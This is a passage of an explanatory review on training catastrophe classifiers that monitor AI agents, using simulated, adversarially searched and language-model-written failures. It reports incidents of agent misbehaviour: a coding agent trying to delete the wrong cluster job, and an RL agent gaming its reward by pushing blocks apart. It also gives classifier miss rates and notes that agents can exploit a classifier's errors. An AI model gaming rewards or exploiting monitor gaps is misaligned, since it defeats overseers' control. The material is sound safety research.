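# Synthetic and adversarially generated failures as training data for catastrophe classifiers

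## Why train a classifier on failures that never happened?

A catastrophe classifier is a model that scores the risk that an AI agent's situation, next action or whole course of action will lead to an unacceptable outcome. Developers run one alongside an agent when some mistakes would be too harmful to allow even once, such as a coding assistant deleting a company's database. Like most classifiers, it learns from labelled examples, but real examples of disasters are scarce. Developers therefore create them by simulating crashes, searching for conditions under which an agent fails, or having a language model write records of an agent doing harm.

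### The agent and its classifier

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to earn more reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in it. Language model agents, which carry out a user's request by running commands or calling other software, also produce trajectories. The written record of such a trajectory is called a transcript.

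Trial and error is a poor way to learn about catastrophes, because an agent that can't plan with a model of its environment has no reason to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Developers can attach a classifier at two points to compensate.

The first is between the agent and the world. The classifier scores each proposed action, and if the score passes a threshold, the system refuses the action or substitutes a safe one. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained such a blocker to imitate a person who had watched an agent play Atari games. Blocking is now routine in at least one large product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run.

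The classifier's score can also serve as a penalty that lowers the agent's reward near danger, so training pushes the policy away from dangerous situations. This changes the policy itself, whereas a blocker protects only while it is running and lets through any dangerous action it misses. However, the penalty doesn't prevent the agent from taking a dangerous action.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail how an agent can forget the catastrophes it has learned to avoid. The agent is a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trains on a store of past experience. As the agent improves, it has fewer catastrophes, and the old ones drop out of the store or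 shrink to a tiny part of it. The network's estimates for the dangerous states then drift until the agent enters those states again. The team built a toy game called Adventure Seeker to show this. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the edge. The network quickly learns to stop before the edge, but with further training it starts always moving the player towards the top, and the player falls.

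The remedy was a second network, F, a catastrophe classifier that Lipton and colleagues call a fear model. It takes a state and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the danger that a catastrophe is close. When an episode ends in catastrophe at step n, the last k states before it go into a danger store and the first n − k go into a safe store, where k is called the "fear radius". If the episode was shorter than k steps, all its states go into the danger store. After every turn, F trains on a batch with half its states from the danger store, labelled 1, and half from the safe store, labelled 0. Dangerous states make up far less than half of actual play, so F will tend to overstate the probability of catastrophe. This matters little when F's output is used as a penalty, because a separate constant sets the penalty's size.

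That constant is the fear factor λ, and it enters the target towards which the agent's own network trains:

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the action led to, and the middle term is the highest value the network currently predicts for any next action a′ from s′. (The printed formula omits the discount factor that normally multiplies the middle term.) In Adventure Seeker, where the reward is at most 1 per step, the team set λ to 40. A state with F = 0.5 therefore carries a penalty of 20, which is more than the agent could collect in many steps at the top of the hill.

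With k = 5, every agent with this penalty stopped dying in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, needed a radius of 20. With a radius of 5, F rose above zero only for the last five moves before a fall, when it was too late to save the pole. The penalty raised the reward in all three Atari games tested and cut deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as before.

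Lipton and colleagues also showed that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, the penalty from an accurate classifier lowers the average return by at most λε. With λ at 40, this bound is informative only if ε is below one in 40, so the method suits catastrophes that a good agent has no need to go near.

All of this requires a full danger store. Dying in an Atari game does no harm, so the agents could die until F had enough examples to learn from. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin et al., 2025) tries to loosen this requirement by deriving a similar penalty from a few demonstrated examples. Someone must still supply these, but the agent does not have to visit the dangerous states itself.

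### How few failures there are

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, N episodes yield Np failures on average, and collecting m failures takes about m/p episodes, so the number of episodes needed grows as the agent improves. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid trained to stay on its feet and found that it fell at a rate of once per 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken about 300,000 episodes. Another 300,000 with the finished agent would yield 2.7 falls on average, with about a 6.5% chance of none. Collecting a thousand falls, which is not many for training a neural network, would take 110 million episodes, or some 370 times as many as the training.

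When people label the data, their time is the limiting resource. Saunders and colleagues needed only 120 catastrophes to train a blocker for a very simple danger in Pong. The untrained agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation the labelling took about four hours. After the agent learned to avoid the danger, the rate fell to roughly one in 100,000, and collecting 120 catastrophes would have taken 110 days.

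For language-model agents the counts are just as small. *When Actions Go Off-Task*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate a computer, reports finding 158 actions in existing benchmark runs that had strayed from the user's request without an attacker's involvement. About 26 of them were harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* relies on 52 real cases, all from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff were deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is at most one alert per 10,000 trajectories, which is only a rough guide to the true failure rate because an alert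 is not a confirmed failure and a monitor can miss failures.

A simple way to make a few recorded failures count for more is to multiply the training loss on each one by 100, or to put 100 copies of it in the data, which has much the same effect. Either change makes the classifier flag more cases that resemble the recorded failures, but neither adds information about other kinds of failure. In Cart-Pole, for example, the pole can drop to the left or right, and the cart can run off either side of the screen. Three recorded failures leave at least one of these four kinds without an example, however heavily they are weighted.

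Experiments give this some support, though none tests it in isolation. Saunders and colleagues weighted dangerous and safe examples equally when training a blocker for the game Road Runner. An early version still let through a kind of death, in a corner of the screen, that looked unlike its training examples. Wrong labels were part of the cause. Lipton and colleagues replayed catastrophic states more often when updating the agent itself, and found no improvement over the ordinary agent.

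Generated failures can add new kinds of failure to the training data, but only kinds that a person or procedure looks for. *StepSafe* (2026) supplements recorded agent failures with 512 unsafe trajectories from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke violations) and pairs each with a harmless counterpart. Among the unsafe trajectories, the additions raised the share of faulty reporting by a factor of 7.9 and the share of botched incident response by a factor of 3.2, but they left environmental harm essentially uncovered.

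### Real failures, near-misses and synthetic failures

A real failure is a dangerous action that an agent took or attempted in ordinary use, without being told or trained to. An attempt counts even if a blocker stops it. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on the cluster and tried to delete it.

A near-miss comes within a stated margin of a failure without reaching it. If the margin is half a metre, a car that passes 20 centimetres from a wall has had a near-miss. Hindsight labels of the kind Lipton and colleagues used work badly for near-misses. When the pole in Cart-Pole tips far over and the agent recovers it, the method stores those states as safe unless a fall follows within the fear radius.

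A synthetic failure is a dangerous trajectory that developers made for training, and they have three main sources for it.

- **Simulation.** The agent acts in an imitation of its environment, where harm costs nothing. On a real computer, a command that wipes the disk forces the developers to restore the machine before the next run, and *MirrorGuard* (2026) judges this impractical beyond about 10,000 samples. It uses a text simulator instead, which keeps a symbolic record of the machine's state.
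- **Adversarial search.** The developers choose inputs or conditions under which the agent fails more often than under random sampling. Uesato and colleagues drew many starting positions for an agent and ran only the one that a learned predictor rated most likely to end in failure.
- **Writing by a language model.** No agent need go wrong at all. The pipeline in *AgentDoG* (2026) draws a source of risk, a way of failing and a consequence at random, then constructs a task, a dialogue and a series of tool calls to match. A variant, risk injection, starts from a harmless trajectory and changes or adds steps: *When Actions Go Off-Task* inserts a harmful subgoal into a run that otherwise completes the user's task.

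### Measuring the errors

A classifier's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a case lowers the false-positive rate but tends to raise the false-negative rate, so either rate means little without the other.

AUROC summarizes a classifier's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two dangerous cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The dangerous case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

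The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on the base rate (the share of cases in actual use that are dangerous), which does not affect any of these measures. The table applies the error rates that Anthropic reports for its deployed classifier (17% false negatives on the real cases and 0.4% false positives on ordinary traffic) to two base rates. The higher rate, 8.1%, comes from the test set in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in which 639 of 7,935 trajectories are dangerous. The lower rate, one in 10,000, is an assumption.

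| | 639 dangerous in 7,935 | 100 dangerous in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged | 530 | 83 |
| Dangerous, let through | 109 | 17 |
| Harmless, flagged | 29 | 4,000 |
| Harmless, let through | 7,267 | 995,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 2% |

Both columns describe the same classifier. Nearly every flag is correct on the test set, but about 49 in 50 are false alarms at the lower base rate. The makers of a largely synthetic training or test set choose its base rate, so the share of correct flags measured on it does not carry over to actual use.

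Error rates measured on synthetic failures may not carry over to real ones either. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the real cases but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The comparison is rough because the classifier is a language model that follows written instructions and wasn't trained on either set, the synthetic cases cover only one kind of harm, and the real sample is small. About nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a 7% miss rate on attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted into real coding trajectories, and warned readers not to treat it as the rate on real traffic.

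When a classifier also learns from generated failures, the problem extends to its training data. The open question is transfer, meaning how well a classifier trained on one source of failures performs on another, and above all whether what it learns from generated failures applies to real ones.

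## How can simulators and learned world models supply crashes and near-misses?

Developers can make an agent crash in a simulator as often as they need. Some simulators follow rules of motion written by programmers. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses such simulators, including CARLA, to stage collisions and cars leaving the road, because these events are rare in recordings of ordinary traffic. Other simulators are world models, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what an agent will observe next, given its past observations and its next action. World models are useful when nobody can write down the rules, but their predictions depend on what the recordings contain.

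### Turning a safe run into a dangerous one

The simplest way to make a safe simulated run dangerous is to disturb the agent's actions. Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry and brakes in time. When the agent chooses to brake, the simulator can weaken the braking, delay it or substitute a random action, then continue from wherever the car ends up. A small disturbance gives a near-miss and a larger one a crash, so developers can get both by varying its size.

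Developers can change the starting state without changing the agent's behaviour. They place the car closer to the lorry, or start it at a higher speed, and let the agent drive. If they start the car too close, it will crash whatever the agent does. Such a run shows the last moment before a crash but not how an agent would get into that position.

Developers can also branch from a log of a real, safe drive. They load the positions and speeds recorded at one moment, change something, and let the simulation continue. SSAM, a traffic-engineering tool, projects 100 paths for each of two vehicles from their current positions and velocities, using randomly drawn accelerations and directions, and finds every point where two paths collide. *Integrating LiDAR Sensor Data into Microsimulation Model Calibration for Proactive Safety Analysis* applies it to rear-end conflicts. *Breaking survivorship bias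 in driving world models* (2026) uses a program called STRIVE to branch from 158 recorded street scenes. In one version of each scene, another vehicle or a pedestrian moves into conflict with the recording car, and a second version avoids the conflict. These pairs are useful for training a classifier because the two versions differ in danger but have the same street and weather.

After the branch, however, the other drivers' recorded behaviour no longer fits the situation. If the agent brakes early, a following car that only replays its log will run into it, although a real driver would have braked too. The simulator therefore needs a model of how people drive, and such models learn mostly from safe driving. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) addresses this by using a small library of real crashes to steer a generator trained on ordinary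 traffic, so that the generated set keeps the real mix of crash types. *AccidentSim* (2025) builds its collision trajectories from real accident reports.

### Margins and labels

Identifying a near-miss requires a measurable margin. Traffic research usually uses time-to-collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A gap of 12 m closing at 8 m/s leaves 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a safety-critical conflict. Researchers choose such thresholds, and a single threshold can group together conflicts that differ in severity. A gap of 3 m closing at 2 m/s also leaves 1.5 seconds, but braking at 0.7 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision, while the first case requires 2.7 m/s².

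If the car that is 12 m from the lorry at 8 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 8 m to stop. If it brakes at once, it stops with 4 m to spare. If it waits 0.4 seconds, it stops with 0.8 m to spare, and if it waits 0.6 seconds, it hits the lorry at about 2.5 m/s. A yes-or-no crash label treats the first two runs as equally safe and puts the third in a different class, although the car brakes only 0.2 seconds later in the third run than in the second. A graded label, such as the smallest gap reached, preserves the order of all three. It also lets a classifier learn something from a data set with no crashes.

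The grade can depend on the setting. In *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024), a conflict has intensity n if the road users come closer than they would in n comparable encounters, so a one-metre gap scores much higher on a motorway than in a car park.

Both kinds of label describe what happened, while a blocker needs to know what can still be prevented. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, compute this for robots with a safety value V:

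V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

Here z is the present situation and ℓ(z) is its margin, which is negative in a failure. The maximum is taken over the actions available now, z′ is the situation each action would lead to, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Because of the minimum, a failure ahead makes V negative unless some action avoids it. The car that waited 0.6 seconds is still 7.2 m from the lorry when it brakes, so ℓ is positive, but V is negative if the car can brake no harder than 4 m/s². The near-fall in Cart-Pole, which hindsight labels mark as safe, would get a value close to zero. Seo and colleagues learn ℓ from yes-or-no labels, so a graded danger score can be learned without graded labels.

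### Learning from hypothetical trajectories

Simulated runs still need labels, and a person can judge only a small number of them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that generates the trajectories most worth asking a person about. ReQueST uses the answers to train a reward model that covers both the agent's task and the dangers, so a catastrophe classifier is one part of that model.

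The method starts with an agent taking random actions in the training environment to collect exploratory data. The team then fits a generative model to the resulting trajectories. The model computes the probability p(τ) of a trajectory τ by multiplying the probability of its first state by the probability of each next state given the previous state and action. If the states are images, another network compresses them into short lists of numbers. The only other data used at the start is a small set of labelled demonstrations.

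ReQueST then composes trajectories from scratch, by adjusting their states and actions until they score as high as possible on a criterion J. There are four criteria, and each produces its own trajectory:

- **Uncertainty.** The reward model is a group of four networks, and J measures how far their predictions for the trajectory disagree.
- **High predicted reward.** Some behaviour that the reward model rates highly is in fact bad, and a person who sees it can correct the mistake before an agent exploits it.
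- **Low predicted reward.** This adds unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary play.
- **Novelty.** J measures the distance from all trajectories labelled so far.

On its own, J would favour trajectories that could never occur or that a person could not make sense of. ReQueST therefore maximizes

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where the second term penalizes trajectories that the generative model considers unlikely. With λ at 0 the method can compose almost anything. In the strictest setting, written λ = ∞, every state must be the one that the world model predicts from the state and action before it.

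The user labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. The four networks train again on all labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent then uses the world model and the learned rewards to plan its actions. In the navigation task described below, a good step is worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, using programs that knew the true answers in place of users. Two baselines requested labels on trajectories that an agent had followed in the training environment, either pursuing the predicted reward or acting at random. In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap, starting far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. The baselines rarely came near the trap in training,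 so they learned to recognize none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized all of the unsafe states without the agent having visited any of them, and its agent never entered the trap.

This result shows the value of querying unvisited states, but not that a learned world model can depict a danger missing from its data. In the navigation task, the team wrote the rules of motion by hand, set λ to 0 and generated one-step trajectories, so ReQueST could generate queries about any point on the map, including the trap.

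The racing game is a better test of that, because the method had to work with images and a world model learned from random driving. ReQueST beat both baselines and random sampling from the same world model. Removing the criterion that favors low predicted reward hurt performance the most, and the strictest plausibility setting worked best. But a car driven at random can leave the road, so the world model's training data probably included the danger it was later used to depict. The advantage over real trajectories also depended on the change in starting conditions between training and evaluation. When Reddy and colleagues evaluated the digit and navigation models under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

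Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the exercise with real people and a three-dimensional world seen from the agent's viewpoint. The agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours recording about 15,000 exploratory runs, and the team trained the world model on these. Labelling took another 10 hours, in which a contractor watched 700 short generated clips and drew a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 from a search for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

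The trained ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. Across platforms of different sizes, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all of its falls during training were due to contractors' mistakes. In a second environment, the agent had to keep away from two blocks, and the distance between them determined its reward. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward high, and only the ReQueST agent did the task.

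Agents trained with three simple labels instead of curves barely managed to collect one apple. This result is weak evidence about graded danger labels, because the contractors graded only the attraction to apples. For danger, they were told to drop the curve straight to the lowest value as soon as the agent got too close to an edge or a block.

Rahtz and colleagues also removed every run with an unsafe state from the world model's training data and collected new labels. The agent's safety did not change significantly, likely because the contractors marked the approach to the edge as unsafe, so the world model had to show the approach but not the fall. The method depends on such near-unsafe states, and some tasks have none. The team's example is a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. The change is just as abrupt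 when a command deletes a database.

### Do near-misses predict crashes?

Near-misses can stand in for crashes only if they are more common where crashes are more common. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested this at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated five hours of morning traffic at each junction, once with a standard rule-based model of driving and once with a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They then predicted crashes per year from the simulated near-misses and compared the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023.

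The prediction uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating events rarer than any in the data. Liu and colleagues took the shortest time-to-collision in each conflict and reversed its sign, so that higher values are more dangerous and a value of 0 or above is a crash. To the values beyond a threshold u they fitted a curve with a scale σ and a shape ξ. The part of the curve beyond 0 gives the crash risk:

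R = (1 + ξ · (0 − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The yearly crash count is R times the number of hours in a year, divided by the hours simulated. The team either did this for each simulated hour and averaged the five predictions, or pooled the conflicts from all five hours and fitted one curve. The table shows the neural network's results for four of the junctions.

| Junction | Crashes per year on record (95% interval) | From near-misses, averaged | From near-misses, pooled | From simulated crashes |
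|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The averaged predictions fell within the interval at all five junctions, and the pooled predictions at three. The highest averaged prediction was for the junction with the most crashes. The rule-based model gave only zeros or invalid results, though earlier studies had some success with it after tuning it to traffic at the junctions being studied.

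The wide intervals make five out of five weaker evidence, since a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all of them. At junction b, the prediction drops from 1.79 to 0.01 when the same near-misses are pooled, so the choice of statistical procedure can matter more than the data. The police records are also an imperfect benchmark because, as *Evaluation of Roadside LiDAR-Based and Vision-Based Multi-Model All-Traffic Trajectory Data* notes, many crashes go unreported.

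In the last column, one simulated crash in five hours scales up to 1,752 a year, so the figure for junction d corresponds to 27 crashes in five hours. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained many near-misses and hardly any crashes. The network had learned how people get into and out of conflicts, but not how conflicts end in crashes. For a catastrophe classifier, near-misses from such a simulator are therefore more trustworthy than its crashes. However, the study compares yearly totals, while a classifier has to recognize individual dangerous situations. Near-misses can predict how often crashes happen without looking much like them.

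### World models that have never seen a crash

World models that generate video have the same weakness. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests two of them, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents. Each model received the image from half a second before the collision and the path the car actually took, and had to generate what came next. Vista produced a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. Most often the generated car left its prescribed path, for example by stopping short. In other videos the two vehicles moved at the same speed, so the gap never closed, or the other vehicle vanished. Training data made with such a model would contain few crashes. It would also contain imminent collisions that end safely, which a hindsight label would mark as harmless.

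A third model, trained on 6,194 clips of real crashes as well as on routine driving, produced the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also produced a collision in 8% of 50 safe clips from the same collection, against 2% for the other two models, and in at most 1% of 100 clips from an ordinary driving data set. The comparison somewhat favours the third model, which had trained on other videos from the accident collection, so unfamiliar footage may explain some of the failures of Vista and GEM. But the gap is so large that the lack of crashes in their training data is still the most plausible main cause. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025) similarly reports that general video models failed to generate plausible crashes and that a model trained on crash footage did so much more reliably. Simulators meant to replace real crash data therefore still use it for training.

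The error can also affect a classifier trained inside the world model. Seo and colleagues give a small example with a simulated car and two forbidden regions, one of which the car never enters in the training data. When the car drives into that region, the world model's next image shows it in a safe spot elsewhere. A safety value computed from these predictions therefore indicates that the manoeuvre is harmless.

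Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much their predictions disagree. Checking whether the generated image looks unusual does not help, because the safe spot looks ordinary. They set a limit on disagreement that familiar transitions rarely exceed, and count any transition above it as a failure. This lets the filter steer away from situations the world model cannot predict, including some that are harmless, but it supplies no examples of the missing failures.

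## How does adversarial search find failures that random testing misses?

In random testing, nearly all runs use conditions that the agent handles well. Developers can instead use adversarial search to find conditions in which the agent fails, which gives them dangerous trajectories to train a classifier on. They can also use it to find dangerous cases that an existing classifier scores as safe, and add these to its training data.

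The second search needs a more careful judge. A simulator can register by itself that a car has hit a wall. But if the classifier has passed a case as safe, something other than the classifier must decide whether the case is in fact dangerous, and this is usually a person. (An agent that learns under a classifier's penalty can also find its errors, without anyone intending it to.)

### Predicting where the agent will fail

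Uesato and colleagues search over starting conditions, written x. For the simulated humanoid, x is its starting pose. They also tested a car in a racing game, where x is the shape of the track and any collision with a wall is a failure. Chance affects what happens after the start, so the agent may fail from the same x in one run and not in the next. The failure probability predictor f(x) estimates the probability that a run from x fails. It is a catastrophe classifier for starting conditions, but its false alarms do much less harm than a blocker's, because the developers waste only one run if f overestimates the risk of a harmless pose.

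With a perfect predictor, the quickest way to get a failure would be to run the agent from the single worst x again and again. A learned predictor makes mistakes, and its highest score anywhere may be one of them. The search therefore works with random candidates:

1. Draw n starting conditions from the ordinary distribution.
2. Compute f for each, which takes far less time than a run.
3. Run the agent from the candidate with the highest score.
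4. If it does not fail, start again with new candidates.

The team used 1,000 candidates per run for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid. Using ten times as many candidates made the search about twice as fast, and using a tenth as many made it four to five times slower.

Learning f is difficult because the finished humanoid hardly ever falls. The same agent fell far more often earlier in its training, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on the training logs, which already contain those falls. Each record holds the starting condition, whether the agent failed, and a description θ of the agent at that moment, which includes how far its training had progressed and, where relevant, how much random noise training added to its actions. The network learns f(x, θ), and the search then sets θ to describe the finished agent.

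Weaker agents are informative if the predictor splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g is the difficulty of the starting condition and h is the weakness of the agent. Suppose an early version of the car crashes on 40% of tracks with sharp bends and 2% of gentle tracks, while the finished version crashes on 0.4% and 0.02%. Sharp tracks are 20 times as dangerous for both versions, so g is the same and only h has fallen, by a factor of 100. The early version crashes 100 times as often, so the network can learn g from a hundredth of the runs. It may still estimate h badly for the finished agent, which rarely crashes, but this doesn't affect the search because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking of the tracks.

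For the median of five driving agents, random testing needed about 1,000 episodes to find a crash, while search using the predictor needed 5, a 198-fold reduction. For the humanoid, the number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33, a 3,100-fold reduction. That search took 6 minutes on average instead of 77 hours, after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had led to failures in training, beginning with the most recent. This search took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall for the median humanoid. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those starting poses but still fell from others. Testing only on old failures can therefore make an agent look safer than it is, whereas the predictor generalizes from those failures to new poses.

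All these gains depend on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. If the finished car had learned to drive much faster and crashed at the end of long straights, a predictor trained on its slower predecessors would rate tracks with long straights as easy, and the search would avoid them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient in such a case. Both of their tests compare an agent with earlier stages of itself, where we would most expect failures to be related. The tests give little reason to expect the same of a new agent with a different design.

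### Recovering the true failure rate

Searched runs fail far more often than ordinary ones, so the share of failures among them says nothing directly about ordinary use. Importance weights correct for this. Each run counts in proportion to how much more or less likely its starting condition is in ordinary use than in the search:

weight of x = (probability of x in ordinary use) / (probability of x in the search)

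The average of weight × failure, where failure is 1 if a failure occurs and 0 otherwise, then estimates the ordinary failure rate. The estimate is correct on average if the search has some chance of choosing every condition that can lead to a failure.

Suppose 1% of tracks have sharp bends, and the search spends half of its 2,000 runs on them.

| | Sharp tracks | Gentle tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary runs | 1% | 99% |
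| Share of searched runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Chance of a crash | 20% | 0.1% |
| Crashes in 2,000 searched runs | 200 | 1 |
| Crashes × weight | 4 | 1.98 |

The car crashes in 201 of the 2,000 runs, or about 10%. The weighted total is 5.98. Dividing it by 2,000 gives 0.299%, which is exactly the ordinary rate (1% × 20% + 99% × 0.1%).

The weights also matter for training a classifier. In ordinary use, a third of this car's crashes happen on gentle tracks. Among the searched crashes it is one in 201, so a classifier trained on them without weights would learn almost entirely about sharp bends. Weighting restores the ordinary mix, but then a single crash has to represent a third of all crashes, and the classifier learns no more about gentle tracks than that one example contains. (The probabilities it outputs would also need correcting.)

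To estimate failure rates, Uesato and colleagues draw starting conditions at random and keep each with probability √f(x), which gives the least noisy estimate if f is accurate. They weight each kept condition by the average of √f over ordinary conditions, divided by that condition's own √f(x). To estimate the true rate within a factor of three 95% of the time, the method needed 750 runs for the car, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs, while random testing needed 510,000.

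These reductions, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure. A search ends at the first failure of any kind, but an accurate estimate requires runs that include all the common kinds. The smaller figures are probably the better guide for training data, since a classifier also needs a variety of failures.

### Keeping the search to plausible conditions

The search described so far cannot select an impossible starting condition, because it only picks from conditions drawn from the ordinary distribution. For the humanoid, the team took starting poses from another trained agent's runs and excluded every run that ended in a fall, so standing was possible from every pose. Other searches control events during a run, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other drivers. Without constraints, these searches can nearly always force a failure, for example by making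 an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment. A 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, calls balancing failure discovery with realistic scenarios the central challenge of such methods.

Adaptive stress testing handles this by searching for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start from a simulator with a probability model p(x | s), which gives the chance of each disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. They look for the sequence of disturbances with the highest total probability among those that end in failure. A reinforcement learning agent acts as the adversary and chooses the disturbances. Its reward at each step is

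- log p(x | s) while the run continues,
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure,
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the run stayed from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary loses more reward when its disturbances are less likely. A swerve with a probability of one in a million reduces the reward by 13.8. Three ordinary disturbances with a probability of one in 20 each reduce it by 9.0 in total, so if both sequences end in a crash, the second earns the higher reward. The distance d ranks harmless runs by how close they came to failure, so near-misses can guide the search before it has found any failures.

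Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and looked for near mid-air collisions between two or three simulated aircraft. They had only a compiled version of the system and could not see its internal state, so their adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and replayed them to return to an earlier situation. A variant runs two systems side by side and searches for likely failures of the new one that the old one avoids. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the approach to self-driving cars and reports that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than the tree search used for aircraft and found failures that were more likely to occur.

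The result cannot be more realistic than the model p, which engineers write by hand or fit to data. A driver model fitted to mostly safe traffic will tend to underestimate the probability of the disturbances that precede real crashes, so the adversary will avoid them.

A likely crash may also be one that no driver could have prevented. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by replaying each generated crash. The other vehicle follows the same path, but a model of a careful and competent driver, based on a United Nations regulation, controls the tested car's braking. If the model avoids the collision, the original crash counts as the tested car's failure.

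By this test, the car was at fault in only 7.3% of the crashes from STRIVE, the program from the previous section that turned recorded street scenes into conflicts. It was at fault in 21.1% and 44.8% of crashes from two other generators. The adversarial vehicles in these three sets also moved implausibly, exceeding the set limits on acceleration, jerk or sideways force in 13% to 73% of time steps. With the team's own generator, CARS, the car was at fault in 88.7% of crashes, and motion was implausible in 0.04% of time steps. CARS uses a model of traffic to propose movements, trains that model further to create conflicts that build up gradually, and switches to another vehicle if that one becomes the greater threat.

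The comparison comes from the developers of CARS. Its reference driver can only brake along the car's original path, so steering might prevent some of the crashes it fails to avoid. In roundabouts, where braking alone helps less, the share of CARS crashes that the reference driver could avoid fell to 57.5%. With two other reference models, the share in the main test was 79.7% and 97.1% for CARS and at most 7% for STRIVE, so the large gap does not depend on the choice of reference.

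Unavoidable crashes are poor training data for a classifier meant to block dangerous actions. If the last few seconds before each crash are labeled dangerous, the classifier learns to flag a car that was driving normally when someone drove into it. Blocking the car's action would not have prevented the crash, and flagging the same driving in ordinary traffic is a false alarm.

### Searching for what the classifier misses

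In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Redwood Research tested the second kind of search on text. They deliberately picked a simple catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a classifier must reject the new sentence if it introduces an injury to any person or animal. Illness and death count as injuries. Letting an injury through is a catastrophic failure.

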